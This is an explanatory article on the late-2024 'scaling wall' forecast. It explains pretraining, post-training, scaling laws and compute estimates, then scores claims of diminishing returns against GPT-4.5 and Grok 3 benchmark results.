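# The late-2024 scaling-wall forecast, scored against the frontier models of 2025

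## How language models are trained and what scaling laws predict

The scaling-wall forecast was the expectation that progress in artificial intelligence would slow or stop because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. It became common after a run of press reports in November 2024 and concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes what is likely to come next. Developers build these models in stages, and the November reports were about the first. The stages differ greatly in what they cost and what they change, so smaller gains from one stage need not mean slower progress in the finished product.

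### From raw text to a reasoning model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and has traditionally been the largest. The developer runs a huge body of text through the network in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts and programming languages because they help it predict text.

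Many developers keep the details of training secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of the institute's model. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them.

Pretraining produces a base model. It holds most of the final system's knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions in the same style. In practice, the end of pretraining is a little blurred. The Olmo team added two short runs of 100 billion tokens each, one heavy in mathematics and code ("midtraining") and one on long documents, before calling the result a base model.

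Post-training is all the training after that. Developers fine-tune the base model on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters using a score for each output. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training used to take very little computation compared with the earlier training. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training, which is under 1% of the total. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, calculated that preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a much larger open model, took roughly one eighty-thousandth as much arithmetic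 as training the original model. Token counts understate the effort, though. Post-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lasted about nine days of a 56-day schedule, because the team ran each step several times with different settings and tested the results.

Reasoning training is a kind of reinforcement learning that is now done at a much larger scale. The model writes many long attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise or code with tests. Correct answers earn a reward, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to them more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without example answers. Its rewards came only from rules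 that checked whether the answer matched, whether the code ran and whether the output had the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, the company therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a selection of outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning a second time for helpfulness and harmlessness.

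The effect on problems with checkable answers is large. On MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 43.8% as a base model, and its fully trained reasoning version scored 96.2%. The two scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough guide. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two successive OpenAI reasoning models, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

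Test-time compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. The model's parameters are fixed by then, but it can use more compute by writing longer reasoning before it answers, or by making several attempts from which the system picks one. The cost recurs with every question, whereas the developer pays for training once. Scaling up test-time compute has become widespread across developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for the governments behind the AI safety summits.

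### Counting the computation

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a model's final training run. It excludes failed runs and experiments, so it is smaller than the total compute the developer used on the project.

A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

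training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the six by counting operations per parameter for each token. The network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which makes two operations. A pass back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, adding four. For Olmo 3, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Joint Research Centre tested the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. The rule ignores the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of each text, so it would give too low a figure for training mostly on very long documents.

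The word "active" matters because the two common model designs differ in how many parameters they use per token. In a dense model, such as Olmo 3, every parameter is used to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of the network are divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion total parameters might use 100 billion for any one token, so pretraining it takes about as much compute per token as pretraining a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Total parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to training compute.

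If a developer does not publish its token count, outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts that fraction at 30 to 50% for large runs in its method notes, *Estimation*. Where both methods are possible they agree well, and the Joint Research Centre found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The uncertainty is much larger for secretive developers. Epoch AI marks some of its estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, as "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower.

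The same counting works for test-time compute. Writing a token takes only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter. A dense model with 32 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning spends about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP on the answer, fifty times what a 200-token reply would take. About 1.6 billion such answers would use as much compute as Olmo 3's pretraining. A popular service can produce that many, so model size still matters to developers after training.

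### The scaling law

The natural measure of success in pretraining is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 (in natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later work usually writes the curve, or scaling law, as

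L(C) = L0 + A·C^(−a)

where C is training compute and A and a are constants that researchers fit to measured runs. L0 is a floor. Nobody can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next, so some error remains however large the model. Only the second term, the reducible error, responds to compute, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls.

If a = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible error by another 11%. The table starts from a reducible error of 1, and its last column shows scores on an invented benchmark.

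| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible error | Gain from this step | Score on an invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | 2% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.069 | 99% |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and yields an improvement about a tenth smaller, even though the scaling law holds exactly. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute.

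The real exponent is uncertain, and the result is sensitive to it. The figure of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted it to the whole loss with no floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and arrived at

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

with N for parameters and D for tokens. If a developer divides its compute between the two in the best way, this works out to an exponent of about 0.15: a tenfold increase cuts the reducible error by some 30%, and 90 times the compute halves it. That sounds far more generous, but by this fit most of the loss is already floor. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its results, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would remove about 0.07, less than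 4% of the total.

The law therefore predicts shrinking gains, which are not by themselves a sign that pretraining has stopped working. Evidence of a wall in the strict sense would be a large run whose loss was clearly above the curve. A separate complaint, that the next tenfold step costs more than it is worth, can be true even if the curve holds perfectly. The curve is also not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

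Reasoning training follows a different curve. It is measured by the share of problems the model solves, which cannot exceed 100%, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits that share with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this curve and a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount, both fit the observed runs closely. Forecasts from either curve were reliable only up to about twice the observed compute, and were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. The basis for prediction is therefore much weaker than in pretraining.

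### From prediction error to scores and usefulness

Lowering a model's loss does not improve what users notice at an even rate. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as the loss falls. On many tests of mathematics and code, small models score no better than chance. Scores then climb steeply, and flatten once few questions are left that the model gets wrong. Because small models score so poorly on these tests, Ettinger and colleagues had to build a set of easier measures for their small experiments. They also note that other tests stop being informative when a model's error rate gets close to that of the answer key.

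The invented benchmark in the table follows such a curve, with a score of 1/(1 + e^(20(x − 0.8))) for a reducible error x. The second tenfold step cuts error by less than the first but adds 39 points, compared with 12 for the first. The last step adds two. Somebody who watched only this benchmark would report a breakthrough and then a wall, although the underlying error fell smoothly throughout. Scores on a harder benchmark, with its steep part at lower error, would start to climb where these level off. Compute is a weaker guide when comparing developers. Epoch AI notes that it predicts scores well within one family of models but less well when data and training methods differ.

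Scaling laws predict a model's usefulness even less directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results do not reliably predict how well a system will work in real use. Usefulness also depends on price and speed, and a model with ten times the active parameters needs about ten times as much computation for every token it writes. By the Chinchilla fit, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that ratio does not account for the computation needed to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more tokens, accepting a somewhat higher loss for a model that costs less to run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained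 on about 170 tokens per parameter.

A better training recipe or better data can also lower the loss as much as a larger run would. Researchers measure this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, the standard example, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change in proportions alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of between 1.75 and 4, depending on the size of the run. In the illustration above, a gain of 4 would cut the reducible error by about 7%. Such improvements accumulate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance had been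 halving roughly every eight months.

The effect of data quality is harder to measure. Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with roughly a sixth of the training tokens. But they compared finished models, and Alibaba has not released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction in tokens came from better pretraining text and how much from the training that followed.

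## What the late-2024 reports claimed and how to score them

Within five days in November 2024, three news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from bigger models. The reporters relied mostly on unnamed insiders, and nobody outside the companies could yet try those models. Commentators then used these stories to make a much broader forecast than the insiders had.

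### What the insiders reported

The first story came from The Information, a subscription technology news site, on Saturday 9 November 2024. Its reporters wrote that ChatGPT's audience was soaring while its underlying models appeared to be improving more slowly. Their main example was Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next large model, which it released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quoted the central passages that week. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Some employees who tried it agreed that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee thought it was better at language tasks but possibly no better at coding. It might also cost more to run, according to a passage quoted in freelance journalist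 Garrison Lovely's Obsolete Newsletter.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) also relayed that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, and concluded that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. The scaling law does not support that conclusion. The last four fifths of a run multiply the training tokens by five, which cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by about 36% in the Chinchilla formula. Most of the total loss is irreducible, so the finished model might still seem only modestly better, but reaching an older model's level early is not evidence of a plateau.

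On Monday 11 November the story spread beyond OpenAI. In Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), three people with knowledge of private matters described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to beat GPT-4. The best-known line was about Ilya Sutskever, one of the earliest advocates of scaling, who had co-founded OpenAI and left that year to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Reuters wrote that, according to him, results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The word "plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase. In the remarks that Reuters quoted directly, Sutskever spoke of a return to an "age of wonder and discovery" and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". These remarks are compatible with a plateau but don't assert that one had occurred.

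Reuters also reported that laboratories were exploring test-time compute as a way around the problem, and that OpenAI had already based its o1 model on it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, had told a conference that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and an exact score, so the comparison is weak evidence about open-ended work.

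Bloomberg's story followed on 13 November and covered three companies. In the copy NDTV carried, two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and that, as of late summer, it struggled with coding questions that were not in its training data. Two people partly blamed a shortage of coding data. Three people said Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which it never released under that name, and found that the model did better on evaluations than the older Opus. One person said the gain was smaller than it should have been, given the model's size and what it cost to build and run.

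The two stories' agreement on Orion is weaker corroboration than it seems, because both relied on unnamed insiders, perhaps some of the same ones. The insiders also made different comparisons. Employees quoted by The Information compared Orion's gain with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's sources compared it with the shorter step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The longer step combines gains from pretraining and post-training, because OpenAI first released GPT-3 in 2020 as a base model and released GPT-4 only after post-training. Orion was still in post-training when Bloomberg's sources spoke. None of the insiders described a larger model as no better overall than a smaller one.

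### The four claims in the forecast

Most of this reporting was about models that already existed. Readers turned it into a forecast by extending it to future models in four ways, which people often called a "wall" without distinguishing between them.

The smaller-step claim is that the next scale-up would improve models less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did. It is the closest to the reporting, because OpenAI employees had described Orion in almost those terms. Lovely had predicted a smaller jump before the reports, in June 2024, citing rumours from the laboratories and a shortage of good training data. He credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with arguing for diminishing returns that April. The journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, suspected that the laboratories would keep being disappointed as they scaled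 up.

The plateau claim, that more pretraining would yield little or nothing, is much stronger. Its main source is Reuters' paraphrase of Sutskever. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the claim that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling, although the story it summarised described a gain. Lovely also wrote that returns to scaling up pretraining appeared to be plateauing, but he distinguished this from the idea that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall.

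The shift claim is that laboratories would turn to post-training and test-time compute. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* quoted a sentence from The Information's story that made this claim and suggested a different kind of scaling law might result. The Information recalled in a follow-up column that Altman had told a Reddit user who asked about GPT-5 that OpenAI was prioritising o1 and its successors because computing resources were limited. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, made the strongest version of the claim, telling Reuters that she expected the industry to move away from massive pretraining clusters towards data centres that run finished models. OpenAI's plan was less drastic, since it intended to apply o1's training method to more and bigger base models.

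The slowdown claim, that AI progress overall would slow, came mainly from outside the laboratories. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Bloomberg that models would keep improving but that the earlier pace could not last. Lovely expected improvement to continue, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* described industry concern about a significant slowdown or even a burst bubble.

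The slowdown claim follows from the plateau claim only if nothing else makes up for weaker returns to pretraining, and much of the argument in late 2024 was about that assumption. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* rejected it, arguing that pretraining is only one part of development. In a passage that Willison (2024) posted in December, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accepted the reports' narrower claim that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought the wider conclusion was false because developers could now also scale the compute they spent after training.

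Altman replied on 14 November by posting "there is no wall" (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but was not certain. Both men ran companies that depended on investors' belief in continued progress, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Lovely pointed out that Sutskever had the opposite incentive, because SSI had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if money mattered less.

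### Sutskever's view in December 2024 and November 2025

Sutskever explained himself more fully in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported him saying that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. Low (2024) reported that he also said existing data could still take AI further. In the transcript that xiyuanyang-code posted in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he mentioned agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and test-time compute as possible successors.

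A shortage of text could stop developers from scaling further even if the scaling law still holds, because the best use of a larger compute budget needs more tokens as well as more parameters. If so, every developer that depends on the same public text should have trouble, and one that finds new data or learns more from existing data should have less.

Ilya Sutskever returned to the subject a year later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025, although in 2024 he had placed it in the 2010s, and said the field was now back in an age of research, only with big computers. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make models different "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything. Judging from posts on Twitter, he thought Google's Gemini team might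 have found a way to get more out of pretraining, but he said the data would eventually run out. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years.

Within days, Sutskever qualified this on X. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described this as walking back his comments. It was partly a clarification, since he had already told Patel that current systems would continue to improve, though "peter out" fits poorly with the claim that progress will not stall. Either way, "plateaued" seems stronger than his position supports.

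In his account, models lack reliable generalisation. They learn far less from each example than people do, and they fail at simple tasks after passing hard tests. He suspected that companies make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks with well-known benchmarks in mind. Rising benchmark scores cannot refute his view, because it predicts them. The view therefore falls mostly outside the four claims, but it is a reason for caution in scoring the slowdown claim on benchmarks alone.

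### Three senses of "returns"

People who argued about diminishing returns to pretraining often meant different quantities. Some meant prediction error, the loss that scaling laws describe, while others meant benchmark scores or the value a user or developer gets per extra dollar. The same claim can be true of a model in one sense and false in another.

In the previous section's illustration, suppose that a developer goes from 1,000 to 10,000 units of compute and the scaling law holds exactly. Suppose also that there is a harder benchmark with the same S-shape, whose score is 1/(1 + e^(20(x − 0.65))), where x is the reducible error. If the developer enlarges the model and its training text in equal proportion, each grows by a factor of about 3.2, so each token the model generates costs about 3.2 times as much.

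| Measure | Step from 100 to 1,000 | Step from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in reducible error | 0.086 | 0.077 |
| Score on the easier benchmark | 53% to 86% | 86% to 97% |
| Score on the harder benchmark | 5% to 24% | 24% to 59% |
| Change in cost per correct answer, easier benchmark | × 1.9 | × 2.8 |
| Change in cost per correct answer, harder benchmark | × 0.7 | × 1.3 |

The new model's prediction error and its scores on both benchmarks refute the plateau claim. The smaller-step claim holds on the easier benchmark but not on the harder one. The new model is a worse purchase than its predecessor was, because it raised the cost of a correct answer on the harder benchmark, while its predecessor had lowered it. Customers whose problems the old model could not solve at all might still want it.

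Bloomberg's account of Claude 3.5 Opus fits this pattern, with better evaluation results but a poor return on the money. The researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Scaling realities* in November 2024, arguing that scaling still worked technically while improvement for users, especially average ones, was slowing. Brown also had doubts about cost. In a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPTs are maxed out*, he asked whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that at some point "the scaling paradigm breaks down".

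The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, questioned whether a smooth curve counts as success. He argued that people would normally say a method scales badly if it needs exponentially growing inputs for each visible gain. Better algorithms reduce the inputs needed at every point without changing the shape of the curve. Ord is right about the shape, but it was the same throughout the years of rapid progress, so the shape alone cannot explain why progress should slow in 2025.

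### What would count for and against each claim

The table sets out the tests in advance. "Larger" means substantially more pretraining compute, ideally about ten times as much, because doubling compute should produce only a small gain under any version of the scaling law.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller step | A larger model improves less on its predecessor than GPT-4 did on GPT-3, on tests with room left to improve and in users' judgement | The improvement is as large or larger |
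| Plateau | A larger base model has a loss clearly above the curve, or is no better than a smaller one after the same post-training, at more than one laboratory | A larger model is clearly better after the same post-training |
| Shift | Post-training and test-time compute take a growing share of computation while pretraining runs stop growing | Pretraining runs grow as fast as the rest |
| Slowdown | The best available models improve more slowly after November 2024 than before it, on broad measures that have not saturated | The pace holds or rises, whatever its cause |

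Prediction error is a poor test of the claim that the newer step was smaller, because under the scaling law error falls by less at each step even when scaling works as expected. The size of the older step is also uncertain, since outsiders have only speculative estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Only a large difference between the steps should count as support for the claim.

The shift claim needs separate scoring because a shift proves little about returns to pretraining. A company that finds a cheaper way to improve its models will move money to it even if each dollar spent on pretraining yields as much improvement as before. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave that sort of reason in October 2024 when he spoke of "low-hanging fruit" in the new technique.

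How to score the plateau claim depends largely on whether anyone attempted the scale-up. Lee wrote that GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT, but that the models OpenAI released over the next 18 months were widely believed to be not much larger than GPT-4 and might have been smaller. If so, the absence of a leap in that period reflects what OpenAI chose to build, and doesn't show what a tenfold larger run would have achieved.

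The same problem affects arguments from missing products. In February 2025 Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, treated GPT-5's absence as his clearest evidence, since OpenAI had the money and every reason to build it. A shortage of chips or a decision to use them for o1 would explain the delay equally well, and Altman had pointed to both. A repeated choice not to scale is some evidence about value per dollar, because companies rarely pass up purchases they expect to pay off, but it is almost no evidence about prediction error.

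A failed run is stronger evidence, but the cause matters. Reuters noted that hardware is more likely to break down in very large runs, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, warns that getting a better model from more compute is less straightforward than the scaling laws suggest. Running out of data should count as evidence of a plateau, because it would also hold back the next attempt, but execution errors should not. The two can look alike from outside, so the best available check is whether another laboratory succeeds at a similar scale. If one does, the first failure was probably due to execution or to that laboratory's own data.

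All these tests except the one for the slowdown claim require some knowledge of how much computation went into pretraining. When a developer keeps that secret, as Anthropic does for Claude, an impressive new model can count as evidence against a slowdown, but we can't tell whether pretraining contributed to the improvement.

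## The largest pretraining runs: GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Testing the plateau claim requires a model pretrained with about ten times GPT-4's compute. Two such models came out in February 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, called Orion in the November reports, and Grok 3 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth are often listed with them, but they don't help much with the question because xAI used Grok 4's extra compute for reasoning training and Meta never released Behemoth.

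### How large the runs were

Neither OpenAI nor xAI has published the training compute of these models, so every figure is an outside estimate. For GPT-4, the baseline, Epoch AI gives what it calls a rough estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached nearly the same number in two ways. Unconfirmed reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10^25 by the rule from the first section, and reports of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at a third of their peak speed give 2.0 × 10^25.

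There is less evidence about GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI called it its largest model and ended the launch post by remarking that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities, which *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took as a hint of a tenfold increase. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert also estimated ten times GPT-4's compute, assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, but warned that he had no released numbers to work from. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, says GPT-4.5 improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", but that is a different measure from the amount of compute used in training.

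xAI was more forthcoming about Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claims ten times the compute of previous leading models, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), xAI's researchers said at the launch that it took 10 to 15 times as much as Grok 2. The usual figure is about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. As a check, xAI's cluster had 100,000 H100 chips, and if they all ran for three months at 40% of peak speed they would have performed about 3.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26.

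| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from public reports |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10^26 | Commentators' guess of ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | about 3 to 5 × 10^26 | xAI's statements about its chips and about Grok 2 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26, including reasoning training | Epoch AI, from xAI's statements |

Training compute grew tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a much smaller increase than the one before it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by tmychow's figure, so GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much. On the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use, a tenfold increase is a little over half as large as a seventyfold one. Even if every tenfold increase produced the same improvement, GPT-4.5 would have improved on GPT-4 only about half as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3. The forecast of a smaller improvement was therefore likely to come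 true whether or not returns were diminishing.

### What GPT-4.5 could do at release

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". The table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model run at its highest effort setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
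|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real projects) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

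GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2025), GPT-4.5 was post-trained with methods similar to GPT-4o's, along with some new supervision techniques. The pair is therefore the nearest public approximation to the test set out in the previous section, which compares a larger base model with a smaller one after the same post-training. The new techniques make the match imperfect, and the two coding rows show OpenAI's best internal results, but the gains are too consistent to fit a plateau.

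OpenAI left o1, its main reasoning model, out of that table. The system card compares GPT-4.5 with o1 on safety tests, and GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research (OpenAI's research agent) on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran quick experiments on an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and placed its ability to work autonomously between GPT-4o's and o1's. The gap was smaller on GPQA. Epoch AI had measured o1-preview, the first version of o1, at 70%, so GPT-4.5, a larger model that answered without a long reasoning stage, roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, released five months earlier.

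Coding was GPT-4.5's weak point, as insiders had said in November. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o but 23 points lower than o3-mini, a far cheaper model. Interconnects placed it near the middle on most code and technical tests against competitors such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1. However, it completed three times as many SWE-Lancer jobs as o3-mini. The Orion tester who thought the model might be no better at coding than earlier ones was too pessimistic if they meant GPT-4o, but customers who wanted a coding model in early 2025 had better options.

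OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. But when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran online polls comparing the two models' writing, most voters chose the latest version of GPT-4o. Lambert, who reported the polls, suspected that OpenAI had trained that version on GPT-4.5's outputs, which would mean that users had already received some of the benefit of the larger run. He had expected this round of scaling to bring an obvious improvement, but he described the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as okay to good, and the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as great to "really great".

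OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices at the time of $2.50 and $10. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, each problem solved on SWE-bench Verified cost a customer 12 to 24 times as much with GPT-4.5, and each correct answer on AIME about 4 to 8 times as much. In the third sense of "returns", value per dollar, GPT-4.5 was a clear step backwards from GPT-4o. Its price was less extreme compared with that of GPT-4's long-context version, which cost $60 and $120 in 2023. OpenAI's prices fell about tenfold between that model and GPT-4o, so a high launch price need not last.

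OpenAI's launch post warned that the company might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which developers use its models, because the model was so compute-intensive. Altman had said that the company was "out of GPUs". About six weeks after the launch, as tmychow recounts, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. Its next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

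### Was GPT-4.5 on trend?

Whether GPT-4.5 did worse than its size should have allowed depends on what earlier models lead us to expect. Epoch AI tested many models on GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset of GPQA, and compared their scores with their estimated training compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that models below about 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing and that accuracy rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase above that level. The prediction for a new model is then

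predicted score = baseline score + 12 × log10(new model's compute ÷ baseline's compute)

GPT-4 is the obvious baseline. Its June 2023 version scored 33% in Epoch AI's tests. On the trend, ten times the compute adds 12 points, so GPT-4.5 should have scored 45%. It scored 71.4%, which at face value is far above the trend, but the result changes a lot with other baselines. The table assumes 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5.

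| Baseline | Baseline score | Compute multiple | Predicted score | GPT-4.5's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 33% | 10 | 45% | +26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% | 5.5 | 60% | +11 |
| GPT-4o, if it used as much compute as GPT-4 | 53.6% | 10 | 66% | +6 |
| GPT-4o, if it used an eighth as much | 53.6% | 80 | 76% | −5 |

The large surplus in the first row comes mostly from better post-training, data and algorithms, not from a larger pretraining run. On Epoch AI's test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 43% in November 2023 and GPT-4o scored 49% the following May, and OpenAI is not known to have done a much larger pretraining run for either. These improvements had therefore added about 16 points before GPT-4.5 appeared, but the first row counts those points as gains from GPT-4.5's size. The June 2023 model is also a later version of GPT-4. Epoch AI could not obtain scores for the original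 March version, so the total gain since then might be larger still.

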